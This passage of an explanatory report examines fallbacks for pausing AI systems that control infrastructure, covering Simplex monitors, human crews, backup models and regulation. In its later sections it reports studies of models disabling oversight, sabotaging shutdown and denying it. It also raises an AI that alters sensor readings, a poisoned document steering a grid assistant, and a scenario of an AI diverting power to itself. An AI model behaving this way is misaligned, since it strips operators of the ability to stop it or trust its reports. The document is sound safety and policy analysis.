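The simplest fallback puts the system in a state that needs no controller. Suppose an AI runs a gas furnace and has to reset a timer every second. If the AI stops, the timer runs out and cuts the current to the gas valve. A spring then closes the valve, and the furnace goes out. Detection takes a few seconds, and nobody has to make a decision or travel to the site. Industry has long used automatic shutdown. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, cites the safety instrumented systems that halt processes at refineries and chemical plants when hazardous conditions arise.

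This fallback needs a passive safe state and enough power and control to reach it. It typically fails when the system stops in a state that only looks passive. For example, a reactor may appear to be cooled passively but need its cooling tank refilled after three days.

### A simpler controller: the Simplex architecture

If the system has to keep running, a simpler controller may be able to run it. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, pairs a capable but unproven controller, which could be an AI, with a simple one that engineers can verify. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

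1. The AI reads the sensors and proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether the system is still in a condition from which the simple controller could recover it.
3. If it is, the monitor passes the AI's command to the motors or valves.
4. If it is not, or if the AI has sent nothing new, the monitor disconnects the AI and connects the simple controller.
5. The simple controller brings the system well inside the safe region, and only then may the monitor reconnect the AI.

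Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built one for a pendulum that a motor balances upright. The AI was a small neural network. Every 2 milliseconds the monitor calculated an instability index

V = xᵀPx

where x lists the pendulum's two angles and their rates of change, and P is a fixed table of weights. V is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still. At V = 1 it reaches the edge of the region from which the simple controller should be able to recover it, and the monitor switches over. The monitor reconnects the AI only when V falls below 0.1. This gap stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly, which could itself make the pendulum unstable. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the AI began to lose control, and the simple controller steadied it.

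The monitor also switched to the fallback controller if the AI missed a deadline, so pausing the AI would have triggered the switch too. But both controllers ran on one chip, separated only by software, so cutting the chip's power to pause the AI would also have stopped the fallback.

A Simplex monitor must switch to the simple controller while recovery is still possible, and it must switch earlier when the AI is malfunctioning than when it is paused. In the earlier X-29 example, deviations grow at a rate of 6 per second, and full control cannot recover the aircraft beyond 2 degrees. Suppose the monitor and the simple controller together take 0.05 seconds to act. If the AI stops sending commands, the deviation grows by 35% in that time, so the monitor must switch by about 1.5 degrees. If a faulty AI pushes the nose the wrong way at the full 12 degrees a second, the monitor must switch by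 about 0.96 degrees.

The most dangerous error is to treat an unrecoverable condition as recoverable. Nesti and colleagues looked for such errors by running simulations at the edge of their safe region while varying the pendulum's properties by 5%. They found none, but acknowledge that sampling can't guarantee there are none. Their monitor also checked only the pendulum's current state, but a full guarantee would require predicting the next one.

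Simplex is harder to apply to larger systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that a provably safe simple controller can be difficult to create. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that giving each component its own Simplex arrangement does not make the whole system safe, because the components interact. Still, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the last layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use large AI models, so that engineers do not have to prove the AI itself is safe.

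The longer an AI is paused, the more its replacement may have to handle. A simple controller can stop a car in seconds, but one that replaces a paused AI at a water plant may have to run the plant for weeks, through conditions its designers expected only the AI to handle.

### A human crew

People can handle situations that no controller was programmed for, but they need time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, in a passage that Critch and Krueger quote, that people and much faster machines have serious difficulty working together.

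Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The instructor had detected the problem and made the right decision within seconds, but he couldn't operate the student's controls. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

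Takeover can be slow even for someone already in the driver's seat. In a driving-simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control from an automated car. A handover timed for the average driver would be too short for the slowest ones.

A person who takes over the controls may also fail to control the system. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. Two pilots were already in their seats, but neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. One of them raised the nose too far, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the crew never identified the stall, although the airspeed readings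 had recovered within about a minute.

In that accident, the crew lacked practice and misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. An AI could make both problems more common. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It gives no measurements of how quickly this happens.

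A crew taking over from an AI needs instruments that work without it, and a record of what it has changed and left half finished. In the earlier example of the draining tank, a crew that did not know about the open valve might spend the remaining 26 minutes on something else. Critch and Krueger compare the problem to replacing an employee who leaves suddenly. Colleagues need instructions they can follow without the employee's experience.

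The people who take over from the AI must also be available. Shelby argues that a documented fallback without resources is not a control. A human fallback needs staff who can do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. Shelby calls a fallback without such staff "fictional". For example, a company might list its call centre as the fallback for an AI assistant, then cut the call centre's staff because the assistant works well. Shelby writes about British financial firms and uses invented examples, but the argument applies equally to a power plant whose emergency plan relies on people who aren't available to come.

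### An older or different AI model

Another AI model can take over within seconds if the operator has already connected it and tested it with the same tools. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, customers could switch to Opus 4.8. An older model may be less capable, but staff know more about how it behaves.

The backup that takes over from a paused AI typically fails because it shares the fault that caused the pause. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI for engineering and operations, reports that even with ordinary software, nuclear engineers' main common-cause concern in digital controls is a systematic fault, which every identical copy contains. The established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) reports that correlated faults are common in learned components.

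Whether another model helps therefore depends on the reason for the pause.

| Reason for the pause | Older model from the same company | Another company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal order against one model | Usually works | Usually works |
| Outage at the AI company | Probably fails too | Works, unless both use the same data centre |
| Hidden instructions in the data that the AI reads | May obey them too | May obey them too |
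| False sensor readings | Receives the same readings | Receives the same readings |
| Harmful behaviour learned in training | May share it | Less likely to share it |

Even a small overlap in failures makes a replacement model a much less reliable backup. If two AI models shared as many of their failures as the two power supplies in the earlier example, the replacement would fail in about one in nine of the cases where the first failed, instead of one in a hundred.

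Carlucci and colleagues warn that monitors tuned to one model may miss the mistakes of its replacement. If staff suspect the AI of deliberate misbehaviour, a simple controller or a human crew is safer than a closely related AI.

### One store, then forty

Suppose an AI controls the refrigeration at a chemical store with a grace time of eight hours. The AI stops unexpectedly. An alarm reaches the duty manager after 15 minutes, and she takes 30 minutes to confirm the problem and send a crew. The crew takes 90 minutes to drive there and 45 minutes to put the compressors on a simple thermostat and get them cooling again. The total is three hours, which leaves a margin of five hours.

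Suppose the company has forty such stores and ten crews, and all the stores use the same AI model. Shelby points out that trouble at a shared provider affects every service that depends on it at the same time. If the provider withdraws the model, all forty stores lose their cooling at once. Once a crew has the thermostat running at one store, it can drive to another, which takes another 90 minutes.

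| Round of visits | Cooling restored after | Stores saved so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 hours | 10 |
| Second | 5 hours 15 minutes | 20 |
| Third | 7 hours 30 minutes | 30 |
| Fourth | 9 hours 45 minutes | Still 30 |

The crews reach the last ten stores too late. Faster management would not save them, because even instant detection and instant decisions would bring the last round forward only to nine hours. The number of stores that each crew can save is

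(T − detection − decision) / (travel + takeover)

rounded down. Here that is 7.25 / 2.25, or three stores, so the company needs 14 crews for forty stores.

The result is far worse if the stores have no thermostats and a crew has to stay at each one to run the compressors by hand. Ten crews can then save only ten stores, or only five for more than a day if each crew works 12-hour shifts.

Two remedies would cost less than hiring more crews. If whoever orders the pause can delay it by two hours at ten of the stores, the original ten crews can save all forty stores. A Simplex monitor at each store could also connect the thermostat automatically, so crews would need to visit only the stores where that failed. As with the stranded robotaxis, reducing the number of sites that need help works better than adding a few people.

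### Testing a fallback

A drill at any one of these stores would succeed with five hours to spare, so forty separate drills would reveal nothing wrong. The company also has to rehearse a pause that affects every store at once, at least by working out where each crew would be and when. Critch and Krueger similarly warn that a method for handing one car to one driver may not work for an automated air traffic control system, where many controllers would have to coordinate as they took over.

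CISA recommends testing an AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on a realistic copy of the system with real hardware, and only then in the working plant. The same order works for testing a fallback. In the final stage, staff pause the AI and measure how long detection, decision, arrival and takeover each take, so that they know which one to shorten. The AI should be ready to resume, and the drill should end well before the grace time runs out. At the chemical store, staff might restart the AI if the crew has not restored cooling within four hours.

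Drills held on weekday mornings with advance notice will understate how long a takeover takes. Even if a fallback succeeds in 20 realistic drills out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Drills also keep the crew in practice, which is a reason to continue them after the fallback has passed.

### What the CISA guidance asks for

CISA's guidance covers operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA asks operators to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. It also asks them to set thresholds for switching, such as a minimum safe level of AI performance, and to include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their safety procedures and incident plans. Finally, it asks them to list every component that relies on the AI, which would show what a pause might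 interrupt.

The advice on suppliers is that operators should keep control over when AI features are on or off, and ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the supplier. A store whose AI ran on site might have kept its cooling when the provider withdrew the model.

CISA is cautious about giving AI the sustaining function at all. As of December 2025, it held that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. It also advises limiting an AI's active control unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Involving a person helps keep staff in practice, but a person can't be the fallback where the grace time is less than a second.

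Some hospitals have begun this kind of planning. *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that US health systems now design an AI tool's off switch before launching the tool.

CISA's advice is voluntary and sets no maximum handover time or minimum number of staff. The company with forty stores could do much of what CISA recommends by giving each store a manual procedure, training its ten crews and adding the procedure to its incident plan, and still lose ten stores.

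## Whether an AI that keeps a system safe can be paused

If a plant relies on an embedded AI for its cooling, pausing the AI may cause the kind of accident that the pause is supposed to prevent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list human dependence among the reasons why a simple off switch may not be enough. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whom Perez quotes, warns that shutting down an AI agent may be "costly or impractical" where the stakes are high. The argument against pausing has four premises:

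1. The system's safe state is a maintained one.
2. The AI performs the sustaining function, or something that function needs.
3. Nothing else can take over within the grace time.
4. Pausing the AI would do more harm than leaving it running.

The argument concludes that nobody should pause the AI. The comparison of harms would logically be enough for this conclusion by itself, and the other three premises explain why a pause might do so much damage. All four can be true on a given day, but with some preparation operators can often make at least one of them false.

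### Reaching a passive safe state first

The best objection to the premise about maintained safe states is that operators can often bring the system to a passive safe state before they pause the AI, which can keep working until then. An aircraft can land, a trading firm can close its positions, and a chemical store can ship out or destroy its stock. For these systems, the argument justifies delaying the pause by an hour or a few weeks, after which pausing the AI is safe.

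Some systems have no acceptable passive state, though. A waterworks with its pumps off may be stable, but the city runs out of water. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly contrasts a bank, where a failed AI model might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, with a utility, where a failed AI-enabled control system might cut off power or water. The premise is therefore strongest for services that people need all the time, and for patients who can't yet breathe unaided.

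### Three roles for an embedded AI

Whether a safe state depends on an AI is harder to judge, because "the plant uses AI" can describe three quite different arrangements.

| Role of the AI | Example | Immediate effect of a pause | What would make a pause more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs the sustaining function | Sets the speed of the cooling pumps | Cooling stops or stays at its last setting | No working fallback |
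| Advises the people who perform it | Recommends which valve to open | Staff decide without the advice | Staff who have lost the skill to decide alone |
| Optimises normal production | Forecasts electricity demand | Production costs more | Safety margins that rely on the AI's accuracy |

An AI that only advises operators can, in effect, make their decisions. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that helps the operators of an electricity grid diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with one of the documents it consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The operator is short of time, tired of alerts and missing information, so they accept the recommendation and carry it out.

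Optimisation can also become necessary for safety. Suppose an AI predicts a peak demand of 10,000 MW to within 2%, while the older method was accurate only to within 5%. The grid operator therefore cuts its spare generating capacity from 500 MW to 200 MW. If the AI is then paused, the forecast is again uncertain by 500 MW, and the grid has 300 MW too little in reserve. The grid now depends on the AI's forecasts, even though the AI never controlled a generator. In this case, the operator can simply arrange another 300 MW of reserve before the pause.

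### How far each role exists

In the power industry, most documented uses of AI are for optimisation. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists forecasting demand and weather, managing trees near power lines, and demand response, in which customers shift their electricity use to help the grid. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and early detection of equipment problems. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that uneven and unauditable results are holding back wider use.

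AI is increasingly used to advise operators. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to help manage the grid and support its operators in real time. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* describes uses across infrastructure that range from dashboards to real-time load management and, recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. Load management could amount to direct control if the AI sends commands rather than only suggesting them.

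Pendleton and colleagues go further, writing that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. The uses that utilities name don't yet show that AI is essential to safety, because a company that had kept its reserves could lose its forecasts or inspection software for a week and still supply power. Their forecast is more persuasive. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course. They also point out that AI needs power, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable an AI that the grid's operators were relying on to restore power.

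Better evidence may come from New York, where on 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. The commission is concerned about "growing dependency" on systems that can hallucinate, carry bias or break down in unfamiliar conditions. The list would be most useful if it recorded what happens when each AI stops.

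Public evidence is thinner for water, nuclear plants and hospitals. Thapa and colleagues list water and healthcare among the sectors that increasingly use general-purpose AI. In 2024 the owner of California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant announced a generative AI tool for searching the plant's technical documents. Pausing that tool would slow staff down but would not affect the cooling. Many hospitals use software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, and alerts staff. The alerts are advisory, and nurses can still examine patients without them.

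Automated insulin pumps come closer to performing a sustaining function. Their software, which not everyone would call AI, adjusts the insulin dose every few minutes according to a glucose sensor. Although the software performs the function, people can still pause it because designers typically make the pump return to a preset rate of delivery when the automatic mode stops.

As of late 2026, the safe state does not appear to depend on the AI in most documented uses. That could change without anyone deciding it should, as staff lose practice and operators reduce their safety margins.

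### A missing fallback

The claim that nothing else can take over may be true only for now, because people can build and rehearse the fallbacks described in the previous section. An operator who never did so can't treat the gap as unavoidable, but blaming the operator won't help the patients or residents who would suffer if somebody paused the AI tomorrow. These points support delaying the pause briefly, with a firm deadline for building the fallback.

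Operators may also believe that nothing else can take over from the AI simply because nobody has tried an alternative. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". A utility that can't do this can't tell what a fallback would have to do, so it has little basis for saying that none would work.

### Comparing the expected harms

Suppose an AI controls the refrigeration for stored chemicals that catch fire if they get too warm. The staff have three options, which this example compares over the following 30 days. All the figures are invented.

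- They can pause the AI at once. A crew takes over at short notice, with a 2% chance of a fire.
- They can spend a day installing and testing a thermostat, then pause the AI. The chance of a fire is 0.1% with the thermostat, plus whatever risk the AI poses during that day.
- They can leave the AI running for all 30 days.

If every fire would be equally harmful, comparing expected harms is the same as comparing the chances of a fire.

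| Reason for the pause | Daily chance that the AI causes a fire | Pause at once | Prepare for a day, then pause | Leave running for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | 0.001% | 2% | 0.10% | **0.03%** |
| Known fault | 0.1% | 2% | **0.2%** | 3% |
| Suspicion that the AI is acting against its operators | 5% on the first day | **2%** | 5.1% | 20% |

In the last row, the staff think there is a one-in-five chance that their suspicion is right. If it is, the AI has a one-in-four chance of starting a fire each day it keeps running.

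Preparing first and then pausing is often better than either pausing at once or leaving the AI alone, the only two options that the argument against pausing compares. If the daily risk is constant, preparing first is best when that risk is between about 0.0034% and 1.9%. The upper limit is more than 500 times the lower one, so staff can often choose correctly with only a rough estimate of the risk.

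When a pause is a precaution, leaving the AI running is slightly safer for this store. But a pause could still be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to the store, even if it slightly raised the risk there. For example, criminals might be using the same model to break into computer networks.

The company that provides the model may be able to restrict it without pausing it completely. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of measures that includes blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing some of its features and shutting it down. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, people misuse a model for political destabilisation and cyberattacks. The company cuts the number of requests that customers can make, but exempts pre-approved customers with safety-critical uses, such as emergency services and energy firms. It also contacts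 safety-critical customers who lack an exemption to discuss falling back on other systems. Operators can also restrict an AI on site. For example, the chemical store could cut the AI's internet access but leave it in charge of the temperature.

When an AI has a known fault, how soon to pause it depends on the details of the fault. If the AI misreads a sensor only when the outside temperature is above 35 °C, the staff can safely use a cool week to install the thermostat. If the fault might appear at any moment, they have less time, and pausing at once may be better.

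### When staff suspect the AI

If staff suspect the AI is acting against them, its control of the sustaining function is a danger. The exemption O'Brien and colleagues describe would then be a mistake, because it would leave the AI running where it could do the most harm.

Preparing first also becomes riskier. An AI that can read the staff's messages might learn about the thermostat before it arrives. If the AI also supplies the temperature readings, the staff may be estimating the danger from figures it has altered. Perez cites experiments in which models secretly disabled their oversight mechanisms and then denied it. A fallback for this situation has to exist beforehand, with instruments and controls the AI cannot reach.

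We don't know how likely such behaviour is in a real plant. Perez describes a study of 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task, the worst in up to 97% of runs. These tests were artificial, and some models may have suspected that. In a benchmark built from realistic and harmless situations, the rate of misbehaviour connected with resisting shutdown was about 16%. The staff of a chemical store can't determine from either figure whether their own AI is sabotaging them. They need evidence about that AI, such as commands that it sent but did not report.

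The argument against pausing is hardest to answer when there is no fallback. Pausing the AI then makes a fire certain, while leaving it running carries a 20% chance of one. But an expected fire does less harm than a surprise one, because if the store takes eight hours to overheat, people can leave before it burns. Suppose a surprise fire does 100 units of harm and a fire at an empty site does 10. Pausing then has an expected harm of 10, compared with 20 for leaving the AI running with people still there.

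Evacuating the site and leaving the AI on would score only 2, because the chance of a fire stays at 20%. But that score doesn't count the burden of keeping people away for a month or longer, which was partly why emergency responders at Crosby burned Arkema's last six trailers.

### The desalination scenario

The misaligned AI in Perez's desalination scenario controls how a country allocates its energy, and it cuts off the water supply by diverting the desalination plants' electricity to its own computers. Leaving it running would only prolong the shortage.

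Pausing the AI does not bring the water back. If the pause leaves the AI's last instructions in force, the plants stay without power until somebody reconnects them. Even then, they need days to recover, and there is nothing to replace them in the meantime.

The delay in restarting the plants brings forward the deadline for stopping the AI. Suppose the country uses 100 units of water a day, of which desalination supplies 80 and other sources 20. Its reservoirs hold 200 units. With the plants down, the reservoirs lose 80 units a day and would last two and a half days. Once staff have stopped the AI and restored the power, the plants return steadily to full output over three days, during which the country draws 120 units from the reservoirs. That leaves 80 units for the time before the restart, so staff have to restore the power within one day. If they wait until the second day, when the reservoirs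 are still more than a quarter full, the reservoirs will run dry during the recovery.

Rationing would give the staff much more time. If people cut their use by 40% from the start, the reservoirs lose only 40 units a day and the recovery draws another 30, which gives the staff four and a quarter days. Perez proposes that utilities, hospitals and banks be legally required to maintain a minimum service during an interruption involving AI. This example suggests that water utilities should plan that minimum before an emergency, because the first day of rationing saves as much water as any later one.

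This kind of planning is useful even if no AI ever misbehaves. In early September 2026, a bloom of microscopic organisms called cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

### A ban on AI in sustaining functions

One response to these difficulties is to ban AI from performing any sustaining function. CISA's advice against letting large language models make safety decisions comes close to this for one kind of AI. A ban would be easy to understand and would prevent an AI from using its control of the cooling as leverage.

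But a ban could cost lives if the AI is better at the job. Suppose conventional controls lose the cooling at a plant in 1% of years and an AI loses it in 0.2%. Somebody has to pause the AI without warning once every five years on average, and the fallback fails in a share q of those pauses. The yearly risk with the AI is then

0.2% + 0.2q

If q is 2%, the total is 0.6%, and the AI makes the plant safer. If q is 10%, the total is 2.2%, and the plant would be safer without it. The two arrangements are equally safe when q is 4%.

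Showing with 95% confidence that the fallback's failure rate is below 4% would take 74 successful drills in a row, not the 20 mentioned earlier. Keeping the conventional controls installed and in regular use would be a more practical way to get a dependable fallback.

The AI's own figure of 0.2% may also be too optimistic. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems struggle with cascading failures and crises outside their training assumptions. Many years of ordinary operation would provide little evidence of how an AI behaves in a flood that disables the pumps, the grid and the telephone network together. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend limited autonomy, with the type of human oversight depending on the task's complexity and risk.

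Thapa and colleagues call a similar approach "bounded deployment". The AI gets narrow permissions, staff can reverse its actions, and a person has to approve the important ones. Human approval won't work where the grace time is less than a second, but an automatic monitor can still restrict what the AI does. This seems a better rule than a complete ban. An AI could hold a sustaining function if it measurably reduces risk and the operator has shown, by pausing the AI, that the plant stays safe without it. Few operators could meet that standard today, so the rule would at first be close to a ban.

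### Dependence as a reason not to pause

The opposite response is to treat dependence on an AI as a reason to keep it running. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of computing a national security priority, because interruptions at data centres can put vital national functions at risk. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the AI sector is not formally recognised as critical infrastructure and so lacks the protection that recognition brings. Operators can protect data centres from attacks and power cuts and still be able to pause an AI deliberately. The two aims conflict if regulators count every interruption as a failure, because operators would then avoid the drills that keep a fallback working.

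Dependence on an AI can be a good reason to delay a pause on a particular day, as the refrigerated store shows, but a general policy of exempting dependent plants would reward them for having no fallback. Suppose a fallback costs $1 million a year, and a regulator exempts any plant without one from an order to pause. A plant without a fallback would save $1 million a year and avoid the disruption of a pause. After a few years, most plants would have no fallback, and the regulator couldn't safely order them to pause. AI companies would also benefit from making products that are hard to remove, because those would be the least likely to face a pause.

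An exemption should therefore expire. A regulator might give a plant 90 days to build and test a fallback, and charge it for an independent inspector until it succeeds. The terms should also be set before the plant starts relying on the AI. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that AI companies establish in contracts their right to restrict a model, so that customers expect interruptions and plan for them.

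All of this becomes harder the longer it is put off. Pendleton and colleagues compare the spread of AI to utilities' move to connect their systems to the internet, which began in the 1990s, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want safeguards now, before AI is so embedded in infrastructure that reversing course is prohibitively costly. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) similarly warn that a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development will be difficult without early preparation, even if governments want it. Their proposals mostly concern computer chips, but preparation matters for a single plant as well. Once the manual valves are gone and the people who knew how to use them have retired, replacing both could take years.

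Dependence on an AI doesn't have to become permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish delegating work to AI from losing every realistic way of taking it back. People who delegate may still keep the power to decide, the means to replace the AI and institutions that can change the arrangement. A utility could test whether it can take the work back by pausing its AI at one site for a day each year, keeping it ready to resume, and recording whether the staff could have continued without it.
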